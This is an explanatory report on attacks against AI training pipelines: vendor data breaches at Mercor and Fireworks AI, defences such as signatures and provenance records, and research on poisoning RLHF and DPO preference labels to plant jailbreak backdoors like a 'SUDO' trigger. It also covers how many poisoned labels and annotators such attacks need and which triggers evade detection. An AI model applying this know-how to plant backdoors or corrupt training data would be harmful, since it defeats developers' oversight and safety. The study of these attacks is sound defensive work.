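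Contractors sued Mercor, which faced at least seven class actions by late April, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). It lists biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers among the exposed material. One suit covers more than 40,000 people. Some of the complaints go beyond the breach. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's page *USA* reproduces press coverage of allegations that Mercor shared background checks with partners in violation of federal rules, gave clients data collected by monitoring contractors' computers, and trained AI models on recorded interviews. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it strongly disputed them.

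Mercor kept growing after the breach. Its November 2026 funding round doubled the valuation it had at the time of the intrusion. Meta was not among the top customers Mercor named to investors that year, and it is unclear whether Meta has resumed work with the company.

### Copying data and changing it

Cloud services can grant read and write access separately, so a key may let someone download files from a storage bucket (an online folder) but not upload or delete them. Copying four terabytes requires only read access. But the LiteLLM malware collected whatever credentials it found. If those included a Mercor administrator's credentials, the intruders could have changed data as well.

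Nobody appears to have reported altered training data at Mercor. This is only weak evidence that the data is intact, because the company's letter notified people whose personal information was involved, and Mercor had no particular reason to discuss preference labels in it. Other breached companies have addressed tampering directly. Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets, reported an intrusion in July and said it had found no evidence of tampering with them (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

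The gang's motive is better evidence. An extortion gang makes money by selling stolen files or threatening to publish them, and gains nothing from quietly reversing labels unless somebody pays for it. If the intruders got in with credentials from the LiteLLM release, they also had only about a week before the gang announced the theft and people started looking.

A patient intruder with write access would still have several problems to solve:

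- **Timing.** The window runs from the last human review to delivery, and reopens only if the vendor sends a batch again.
- **Other copies.** An item may exist in an online database, a reviewer's queue, a backup and the final export. If three annotators voted on a pair and the exported label contradicts their recorded votes, a simple comparison would expose the change.
- **Logs.** Many storage services can record who changed a file and when. The intruder would need a credential whose edits look routine, or the ability to alter the log as well.
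- **Knowledge of the project.** To plant a particular behaviour, the intruder must know what the fields mean, how the customer will use them and which examples suit the purpose.
- **The customer's checks.** The altered examples must survive filtering, and enough of them must remain to affect training.

Unlike poisoned software, poisoned data doesn't have to run, which gives an attacker one advantage. FutureSearch caught the LiteLLM release because faulty code crashed a machine. A reversed preference label contains no code that could fail, and its file opens normally.

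The stolen material could later help an attacker with some of these problems, even if the thieves changed nothing in March. Annotation guidelines describe what reviewers look for, so an attacker could use them to write false answers that look acceptable. Rubrics and project messages could reveal which customer wants which skill, information that vendors normally keep from their own annotators. Source code might show how the vendor assigns items and where it inserts test questions.

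Identity records would help an attacker get in as a worker. A recorded interview contains a real expert's face, voice and answers to the interviewer's questions. With the recording and the expert's identity document, an impostor could more easily apply under the expert's name, either at Mercor or at a competitor that has no reason to suspect the name. These records stay useful longer than stolen passwords, which vendors can replace in an afternoon, or guidelines, which go out of date as projects end, because experts can't change their faces. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the Mercor files this way.

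### One supplier's credentials at Fireworks AI

An incident in October 2026 shows how read access can turn into write access. Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and trains models on datasets that customers upload. On 6 October it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company has not explained how the intruder got them. A second intrusion followed on 24 October, through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group with financial motives.

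Three customers traced incidents to Fireworks. Uber said that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for the company, without triggering Uber's alerts. At Notion, which makes workplace software, the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had the most serious incident. David cautions that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

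Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that held records of its coding agent at work, mostly from 2025. The key was read-only, but some of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get into Cursor's internal services. One credential found there gave the attacker write access to the cache that serves extensions (add-on programs) to Cursor's users. On 29 October the attacker replaced copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a version that tried to open a hidden remote connection to the user's computer.

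According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the tampered extension was available for about 11 hours and at most 5,000 users received it. Errors in the malicious code and a lack of administrator rights prevented the remote login on most machines. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had credentials exposed in the records, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026).

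A read-only key can therefore lead to write access if the files it opens contain other credentials. Engineers paste passwords into chat messages and support tickets, and Lapsus$ claimed to have both from Mercor, along with a collection of keys. A buyer who wanted write access at Mercor or one of its customers could search this material for a credential that still worked. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Cursor deactivated the Fireworks key, cut the supplier's access to all shared datasets and replaced the exposed credentials.

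The attacker at Cursor changed software, and public accounts of the Fireworks incident do not mention altered training data. But the Fireworks intruders reached some customers' datasets and partly trained model weights. A company that trains through such a supplier could inspect its data before uploading it and still train on altered data if an intruder later edited the file. Fireworks has temporarily suspended customers' self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

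A vendor's first statements after a breach can also be too optimistic. In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' datasets or models, but a month later it reported access to both. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November about a small set of stolen data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. It did not tell Notion that customer data might be involved until 6 November. A customer that asks a breached vendor about tampering should probably ask again after the investigation ends.

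### Checksums, signatures and provenance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other US and allied agencies published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. Two of the three main areas of risk it covers are the data supply chain and maliciously modified data. Its ten recommended steps include checking that sources are reliable, verifying data in storage and in transit, and using digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, but the same methods would suit data delivered by vendors.

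The simplest method is a checksum. A hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns a file D of any size into a number of fixed length, H(D). Changing one character in D gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. The vendor computes H(D) before sending the file, and the customer computes it again on arrival. The two results will differ if the file has changed in between, even if only one label in a million was reversed.

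A checksum stored beside the file gives little protection from an intruder, who can change the file and replace the checksum. A digital signature solves this problem because nobody can make a valid one for a different file without the vendor's private key. The vendor hashes the file D, signs the hash to get s = Sign(private key, H(D)), and sends s with the data. The customer then checks the received file D′ with the matching public key by running Verify(public key, H(D′), s). The check succeeds only if D′ is identical to D.

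A digital signature can only reveal changes made after the data was signed. Suppose annotators finish 10,000 preference pairs, and an intruder reverses 100 of the labels before the vendor's export program signs the file. The program signs the altered labels without the vendor knowing about the change, and the customer's check succeeds because the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

The private key also needs protection. If it is stored on the server that prepares the exports, an intruder who takes over that server can sign anything. The LiteLLM malware collected this sort of secret from the machines it infected. LiteLLM's users had a similar problem, because the malicious packages came from the project's real PyPI account and so appeared official.

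Provenance records can cover the period before export. For each item, the vendor records every step in an entry that includes who wrote the item, who reviewed it and what changed. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so rewriting an old entry changes all the later hashes. If the vendor sends the latest hash to the customer every evening, an intruder cannot secretly rewrite entries from earlier days. Tuesday's edits would then either contradict Monday's record or appear as new revisions that somebody would have to explain.

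After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers compared each release from the preceding months with the source code it was supposed to come from, published checksums for the clean ones, and began signing some of their later releases. The malicious packages would have failed that comparison because their malicious code was not in the public repository. A data vendor could check past deliveries in the same way, but only if it had kept a trustworthy copy of what its annotators originally submitted.

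The table shows what each control would catch, assuming the customer checks it every time.

| Where the false data enters | Checksum stored with the file | Signature at export | Signed record from first submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder edits the file after export | Only if the intruder leaves the checksum alone | Yes | Yes |
| Intruder edits items after review but before export | No | No | Yes |
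| Intruder has the export signing key | No | No | Yes, if other keys protect the record |
| Annotator submits a false item | No | No | No |

Full records are harder to keep than the table suggests. Reviewers legitimately correct items all day, so the system must distinguish their edits from an intruder's, and edits an intruder makes with a reviewer's stolen password will look entirely proper. An intruder can also make changes wherever there is a gap between the records of the outside services that handle the work.

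A customer cannot tell from a signature or log whether an annotator's original answer was honest. It would have to find a false item by examining the examples themselves. With a good record, it could then identify the account that submitted the item and everything else that account had worked on, even if an impostor was using the account, and could remove all of that work and retrain.

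## Planting a jailbreak through preference labels: the ETH Zurich experiment

A dishonest annotator who gets past a vendor's checks must still submit enough false labels to change the model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr of ETH Zurich describe one of the first detailed experiments on how many that takes, using Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models. A couple of hundred false labels corrupted the reward model, but changing the chat model trained against it took about ten times as many. Llama 2, released in 2023, is long out of date, but the figures can still help estimate how many people such an attack would need.

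### What the attacker can do

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. People usually have to search for one, but Rando and Tramèr asked whether an annotator could build one into a model, so that adding a secret word to any harmful request would make the model comply. Their word was "SUDO", after the Unix command that runs another command with an administrator's powers. They call this kind of backdoor universal because it should work even on requests and topics that weren't in the attacker's poisoned data. Most earlier backdoors in language models were narrower, such as those that made a model write negatively about one named target.

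The imagined attacker works on a project like the one described by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers on that project, which Anthropic ran, wrote a message to a model, saw two replies and chose between them. For the harmlessness part of the data they deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a dangerous request was nothing unusual. The attacker writes such a request, puts the trigger at the end, and labels the more harmful reply as the better one. (Anthropic in fact told these workers to pick the more harmful reply, and the published data counts the other one as preferred. A saboteur there would have clicked on the safer reply.)

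The attacker cannot write the replies and has no part in the reinforcement learning that follows. The attacker wants the finished model to behave safely whenever the trigger is absent.

Rando and Tramèr edited Anthropic's public harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 comparisons for training. They used no annotators because collecting new labels would have cost too much. They randomly selected some of the comparisons, added SUDO to each prompt and swapped the two labels. Every poisoning rate below is a share of those 42,500 comparisons unless another dataset is named.

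### Reversing the reward model

For one comparison with prompt p, the reward model's loss is

L = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(r(p, rejected) − r(p, chosen))) ),

where r is the score it gives a reply. The loss is small when the chosen reply scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong. The attacker wants a reward model that satisfies two inequalities at once:

r(p, unsafe reply) < r(p, safe reply)

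r(p + trigger, unsafe reply) > r(p + trigger, safe reply)

A harmless pair of replies shows how swapped labels produce this. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit to repaint the walls. Reply A explains the difference between ordinary wear and damage, and reply B tells the tenant to look it up. An honest annotator chooses A. If the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, it predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31.

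The attacker then submits the same question with the invented word "velquist" at the end, and marks B as better. The reward model has not been trained on this word, so the scores barely change, and the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the scores more when the model gave the label a lower probability. The slope of the loss is 0.73 for the poisoned pair and 0.27 for the honest one, so the poisoned pair has about 2.7 times the effect.

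Lowering A's score everywhere would reduce the loss on this pair but raise it on the far more numerous honest ones. The total loss is lower if the ordinary scores stay the same and the order reverses only when "velquist" appears, with 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. Both pairs then have a loss of 0.31, and both inequalities hold (with A in the place of the safe reply).

### What 212 labels did

Rando and Tramèr trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and tested each on about 2,200 comparisons, with and without the trigger. Accuracy here is the percentage of comparisons in which the safer reply gets the higher score.

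| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 2,126 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |

With 212 poisoned comparisons, the 7B model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a developer running only the usual test would have seen nothing wrong.

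A trigger that reversed every judgment of the clean 7B model would lower its accuracy to 26.7%, because the model already ranked that share of the pairs wrongly. The reversal was therefore almost complete at 5% poisoning and about two-thirds complete at 0.5%. As the poisoning rate rose, the reward model scored harmful replies higher by wider margins, and the scores reversed the most for pairs it had originally ranked most confidently.

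An attacker gained little by selecting examples instead of poisoning them at random. Poisoning only the conversations with the largest gap between the harmful and harmless replies worked slightly worse than random selection at a 0.5% poisoning rate (49.1% accuracy) and better at 3% (29.0%). Restricting the poison to conversations about murder gave broadly similar results. Six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, also produced much the same pattern.

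### The chat model was harder to change

Rando and Tramèr then used PPO to train 7B and 13B chat models against the 7B reward models. To test the chat models, they generated replies to 224 prompts, each with and without SUDO, and scored the replies with an unpoisoned reward model. They deleted the trigger before scoring so that any difference in score came from the reply.

In the published sample replies, the models trained at 1% and 4% still refused or dodged harmful requests that contained the trigger. At 5% the backdoor appeared in both model sizes, and at 10% it was stronger. It also worked on topics that the training prompts had not covered. Either of two changes made the attack succeed at 3%. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations about murder was enough, although the backdoor then worked poorly on other subjects. Running PPO for two epochs (two passes through the prompts) also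 worked, but this backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%.

The reward model is easy to corrupt because it trains directly on the attacker's labels. In this dataset the trigger appears only in poisoned pairs, always with a reversed label, so it predicts the label unusually reliably. Two hundred perfectly consistent examples can stand out because ordinary labels are much noisier. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time when they labelled a sample themselves.

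In PPO, the language model learns only from replies it writes itself, and it begins this stage after supervised fine-tuning on mostly harmless replies. To learn the backdoor, it must sometimes write a harmful reply to a prompt containing the trigger, and the reward model must score that reply clearly above the alternatives. Suppose that one in 20 replies to such prompts is harmful at first. At 0.5% poisoning, one epoch would produce about 11 of these harmful replies among 42,500. At 5%, it would produce about 106, and the reward model would also score them above the alternatives by a wider margin. In either case, the penalty for diverging from the earlier model discourages the change. DPO trains directly on the preference data, without this intermediate stage, and attacks on it need less poisoned data.

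The two-epoch run suggests that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than their number. Two epochs at 3% present the model with 2,552 prompts containing the trigger, compared with 2,126 in one epoch at 5%, yet they produced a weaker backdoor. The second epoch repeats the ordinary prompts too, so the proportion of training that rewards harmful replies stays at 3%.

PPO made the backdoor harder to plant, but also seems to have made it universal. When Rando and Tramèr used only supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the behaviour did not generalise to unfamiliar prompts. Adding Anthropic's helpfulness data to the later stages did not change how well the backdoor generalised.

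The 5% threshold is approximate, because Rando and Tramèr judged success by how far the replies' scores fell and did not report an attack success rate. The murder attack also requires poisoning a larger share of the relevant conversations than the 3% figure suggests. They give no reward model figures for a murder-only attack at 10%, perhaps because the dataset has too few conversations on the subject. If murder makes up less than a tenth of the data, poisoning 3% of the whole set means poisoning more than 30% of the conversations about murder.

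A developer would probably also have noticed something wrong with the finished models. Their average harmlessness on ordinary prompts held up, but a harmless reply can still be useless. In the published samples, the models trained at 10% poisoning often answered ordinary prompts from the test set with only three dots, and even the unpoisoned models tended to reply "Sorry, what?" A developer would investigate such replies even without suspecting an attack. Rando and Tramèr blame their training process, which they call brittle, and argue that a better one could fix the poor replies and still be vulnerable. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

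### How realistic the set-up was

Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF was surprisingly robust and that a requirement of 5% "might be impractical in real scenarios". Several features of their experiment made the attack easier than it would be at many vendors, and at least one made it harder.

Most importantly, the experiment used the same prompts, triggers included, for both the reward model and PPO. Anthropic also reused its annotators' prompts, but for PPO Bai and colleagues combined 137,000 prompts from their dataset with 369,000 that a language model had generated. Among those 506,000 prompts, 2,126 poisoned ones would make up 0.42%, less than a tenth of the 5% that worked in Zurich. To reach 5%, an attacker would need to poison about 25,000 prompts, or 18% of those from the dataset. A developer that used entirely fresh prompts for PPO would leave no triggers for the language model to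 practice responding to.

The attacker also needed to both write the prompt and label the replies, which was a realistic assumption in 2023. Anthropic's project worked this way, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models used in the experiment, also describes annotators who wrote a prompt and then chose between two replies. Later projects have often separated these jobs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset, made for the chip company Nvidia, that took its prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations. Annotators hired through Scale AI and a second vendor only compared the replies, so none of them could have added a trigger.

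Nvidia's project also collected three to five independent judgments of every pair. The researchers kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five people judge each pair and the honest ones firmly prefer the safer reply, an attacker needs to control at least three of the five. If the vendor also assigns work at random, an attacker with 5% of the accounts would get a majority on about 0.1% of the pairs. To decide 5% of the pairs, they would need about 19% of the accounts, or about 37% with three judgments per pair, because they would then need all three.

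Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody would check for hostile labels. That also matched Anthropic's project, where staff reviewed how well the crowdworkers wrote but did not filter them by the quality of their labels. The Safe RLHF project, whose software Rando and Tramèr used to build their experiment, did more. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a two-stage review. The data partner's quality team looked at each batch first. The researchers then re-examined at least 10% of it and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked.

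The 90% rule alone might not stop a 5% attack. Reversing 5% of the labels lowers agreement by at most five percentage points, so a batch that would otherwise score 96% should usually pass. But reviewers might notice that about 213 poisoned conversations all end in the same odd word. A trigger that looks like normal writing would be harder to spot.

Meta also collected safety labels for the replies, and left out every pair in which the chosen reply was unsafe and the rejected one safe. This simpler rule would remove most of the poison in this design, because most of the attacker's pairs are of this kind. An attacker who also supplied the safety labels could falsify them, so the rule works best when someone else, or a separate classifier, judges safety. Searching for dangerous requests would be much less useful, because honest red-teamers (people paid to provoke bad behaviour) routinely write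 them.

The age of the data could have made the attack harder or easier. The replies came from Anthropic's models, so the simulated attacker could not adapt prompts to Llama 2, the model under attack. A real annotator often sees replies from the target model or a close relative, and could concentrate on prompts where the two replies differ most. Anthropic's dataset is also unusually noisy, and Wang and colleagues rate its quality as poor. Annotators on OpenAI's project from the same period agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It is unclear whether cleaner data would make the attack easier. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF resists poison partly because it already tolerates disagreement between annotators, but they left tests on higher-quality data to future work.

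The ETH Zurich researchers also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data. They say they did this for convenience and that the attack works without it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the second claim, because poisoning only the preference data, at a rate of 5%, had almost no effect on a small model, Qwen3 1.7B.

### From percentages to people

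The number of annotators needed to reach a given poisoning rate depends on the size of the dataset and the time each comparison takes, which varies widely. Evaluators for *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute to judge which reply was more harmless. Contractors for *WebGPT* (2021) needed about ten minutes to compare researched answers to questions. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds to read and compare two long replies. At that last pace, one annotator can make roughly 70 comparisons in an eight-hour day, the figure used below.

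Five percent of the Zurich dataset is 2,126 labels. One annotator who falsified every label could produce that many in 30 working days, or six weeks.

The best public figure for a commercial project is still Meta's total of 1,418,091 comparisons, collected to its own guidelines and reported in *Llama 2*. Developers have disclosed little since then. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data as of 2026. The table applies the Zurich rates to Meta's total and to two small specialist projects. Its last column assumes one label per comparison and an attacker who falsifies every label they give.

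| Dataset | Comparisons | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | Working days for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness | about 42,500 | 212 | 1,276 | 2,126 | 30 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 1,418,091 | 7,090 | 42,543 | 70,905 | 1,013 |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | 4,918 | 25 | 148 | 246 | 4 |
| JudgmentBench, law | 1,530 | 8 | 46 | 77 | 1 |

If Meta had collected its comparisons over three months (65 working days), falsifying 5% of them would have taken 16 full-time saboteurs. At one minute per comparison, two or three would have been enough. But an account that got every label wrong would probably be removed before long. If each saboteur falsified only one label in ten to avoid detection, the attack would take about 156 people at the slower pace. An organised group might be able to rent that many accounts, since accounts are traded, but it would need to keep them all for months.

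An attacker who only wants to weaken safety would probably need to poison fewer comparisons than 5% of Meta's total. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and the safety model learned mostly from Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data. Poisoning 5% of that smaller mixture would match the Zurich rate. However, Meta used both reward models to train the chat model, and the Zurich researchers did not test whether a corrupted safety score would outweigh an uncorrupted helpfulness score.

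Annotators also share the work less evenly than the averages suggest. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, or about 4% each. The five busiest contractors for *WebGPT* supplied about half of its data, or about 10% each. On projects like these, a single trusted and productive worker might be able to carry out the attack without false accounts. Nvidia's dataset, by contrast, had more than 6,400 annotators. If they all did equal amounts of work, an attacker would need about 320 of them to control 5% of the labels, even before accounting for the rule about agreement between judges.

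Specialist projects are often smaller, so poisoning 5% of their data takes fewer comparisons. The science and mathematics part of Nvidia's dataset has 4,918 comparisons, so 5% is 246. With one judgment per pair, a single annotator could supply these in four days. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a test of ways to evaluate legal writing, 51 lawyers made 1,530 comparisons. This was a benchmark, not training data, but a vendor could easily run a training project of the same size. Five per cent would be 77 comparisons, about what two or three of the lawyers contributed. Even at 20 minutes each, the longest time the organisers suggested, one lawyer could finish them in just over three days.

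Data from a small project may end up in a much larger training set. If a developer added the 4,918 science and mathematics comparisons to Meta's 1.4 million, the 246 false labels would be 0.017% of the total, far below the lowest rate that Rando and Tramèr tried. They would still be 5% of the specialist data, and perhaps a large share of the reward model's training data on some narrow subject. The murder experiment is the closest test of an attack on a narrow subject, and it needed to poison 3% of the whole dataset. If the developer instead trained a separate reward model on the specialist data, the false labels would remain 5% of its training set.

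## Preference attacks that need less poison

The ETH Zurich attack needed about 5% of the comparisons when Rando and Tramèr mislabelled them at random and trained the chat model with PPO. Other researchers chose the labels more carefully, wrote the poisoned replies themselves, or attacked DPO instead, and one of these attacks needed only a tenth as much poison. The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used models that were small even then and are now several generations old, but they still supply much of the evidence.

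### Longer answers and praise for a brand

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) kept PPO and the 5% rate but tried only to make a model's answers longer. Providers often charge by the token, so a wordier model costs its users more. The attacker changes only labels, so an annotator who just compares replies could in principle carry out the attack.

RankPoison starts with the comparisons in which the shorter reply won. It scores both replies with a clean reward model and keeps the pairs with the smallest gap in score, up to a quarter of the dataset, because swapping the labels on pairs with similar scores does little damage to safety. From these it takes the pairs with the largest difference in length, until it has 5% of the dataset, and swaps their labels.

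The researchers tested RankPoison on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of 330,000 comparisons. The poisoned model wrote a longer reply than the clean model on 73% of test prompts, and its average reply grew from 63 tokens to 86. Randomly flipping labels among the pairs in which the shorter reply had won produced longer replies on 57% of prompts and an average of 74 tokens. Random flipping also raised the share of harmful replies from 7.4% to 13.7%, while RankPoison raised it to 9.9%. In a version that used the word "How" as a trigger, the model gave longer answers to 70% of questions that began with it and to 54% of other prompts.

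RankPoison made a 5% poisoning rate more effective but did not lower the rate. Its method of selecting examples requires the whole dataset and a reward model, which an annotator wouldn't have, but an annotator can see which reply is longer and whether the choice is close. If an annotator favored the longer reply in close cases, a vendor would struggle to tell those labels from an honest preference for thorough answers.

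In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) injected new comparisons and left the existing ones unchanged. They wanted FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, to mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative tone. They used another language model to rewrite good replies to include the mention. The injected comparisons ranked the rewritten replies above ordinary rejected replies and above versions with the opposite tone.

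The researchers added 3,500 poisoned pairs to Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of 349,000 comparisons based on votes on Reddit answers, for a poisoning rate of 1%. They added 2,000 to a part of Anthropic's helpfulness data that has 44,000 comparisons, for a rate of 4.6%. Instead of PPO, they used three rounds of best-of-N training. In each round, the model wrote 32 replies to each prompt and was then trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

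Baumgärtner and colleagues did 24 runs, one for each combination of six entities, two tones and two datasets. They counted a run as a success if the share of top-ranked replies that mentioned the entity in the intended tone rose over the rounds and reached at least 10%. Eighteen runs succeeded. In ten runs, all with a positive tone, the share reached 95% or more. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five runs the share stayed at 3% or less.

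The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks. The attack had no trigger, so these models praised the entity in nearly every answer, even when it was irrelevant, and a developer would notice that quickly. The 1% rate also leaves out an important part of the poison, the rewritten replies that made up 5.1% of the SFT data in the SHP runs. When the researchers used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned model's replies, it rarely chose one that mentioned the entity until most of them did. They suggest getting the SFT data and the reward model's data from different sources, so that one attacker is less likely to reach both.

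### Why a flipped label acts directly in DPO

DPO has no reward model to corrupt. In a shorter notation than before, its loss for a prompt x with preferred reply y₁ and rejected reply y₂ is

L = −log σ(m), where m = β log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ).

Again, π is the model in training, π₀ the frozen copy and σ the S-shaped function. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

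β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x) ).

The expression in brackets raises the probability of the preferred reply, y₁, and lowers that of the rejected one. If an attacker swaps the labels on a safe and a harmful reply, the harmful one becomes y₁ and the model learns to write it. The dataset supplies the harmful reply, whereas under PPO the model would have to produce it.

The factor σ(−m) sets the weight each pair gets in the update. Suppose honest training has made each of the 100 tokens in a safe reply about 10% more probable, and each of the 100 tokens in a harmful one about 10% less. With β = 0.1, the honestly labeled pair has a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.12. Swapping the labels would make the margin −2 and the weight 0.88, about seven times as much. A false label therefore gets the most weight on the pairs where the model has learned the honest preference best.

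### Half a per cent, under favourable conditions

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, another study that is now dated, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used this property to choose which labels to flip. They trained a model with DPO on clean data, ranked all the pairs by margin, then flipped the labels of the top pairs and added a trigger to their prompts. They used the same Anthropic harmlessness set as the Zurich experiment, so 0.5% is again about 212 comparisons.

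The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

| Poisoning rate | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Chosen pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Chosen pairs, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

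After five epochs, poisoning a selected 0.5% of pairs did as much damage as poisoning a random 4%, but after two epochs it did almost none. By a second measure, a clean reward model's scores, the selected 0.5% did less harm than the random 4% even after five epochs (2.46 against 3.02, where higher is worse). The popular claim that DPO needs as little as 0.5% therefore holds only when the attacker is well informed and the developer trains for a long time. With random flips, DPO needed 4–5%, much like PPO.

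The attacker also needs the whole dataset and a copy of the target model trained on the clean version, and an annotator has neither. An intruder with write access at a vendor would have the data but would have to guess at the model, and a substitute might not help much. When Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, only 22% were the same, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either.

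Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned labels. On Mistral 7B, flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. False labels with no trigger directly contradict clean labels on similar prompts, a conflict that a trigger mostly avoids.

### Twenty-two models, very different results

The attacks above were tested on only a few models, so it was hard to know how well their rates would apply to others. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested the same DPO attack on 22 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, making it the broadest of the experiments from before 2025. The poison made up 3% of Anthropic's preference data. The trigger was the ordinary question "What do you think?", and the preferred replies had been rewritten to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration.

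Success was the rise in mentions of a subject, in percentage points, over a model trained on clean data. The average over the four subjects ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Results for a single model also varied widely by subject. Llama 2 7B mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average rose from 8 points at half a billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion.

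The choice of trigger mattered as much as the model. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, "What do you think?" gained the attacker 6 points, while "SUDO" gained 97. Fu and colleagues found that phrases that didn't fit the surrounding text generally worked best. This helps defenders, because such phrases are also the easiest to spot in a dataset.

A backdoor can also respond to triggers that were not in the poisoned examples. In one test, prompts stated the current year, which was 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned 3% of preference pairs and 2022 or 2023 in the clean ones. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 on prompts with the clean years and 27 on prompts with the poisoned years. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in the training data. A model poisoned this way could therefore perform well in thorough testing one year and become less helpful the next.

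A different attack swapped the preferred and rejected replies in 5% of a dataset called UltraFeedback to make answers worse whenever the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty fell by no more than 12.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose linearly with the rate. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their fitted line for Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14b suggests otherwise. On that line, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies mentions by about 4.7, but a rate of 0.1% raises them by only about 17%, from a starting level well below one reply in a thousand. The line is a rough guide, since it greatly underestimates the rise measured at 3%.

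### How many false labels the theory requires

A proof could rule attacks out, whereas experiments only show what worked in particular cases. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) analyses label flips in DPO. "Offline" means the preference data is fixed before training starts.

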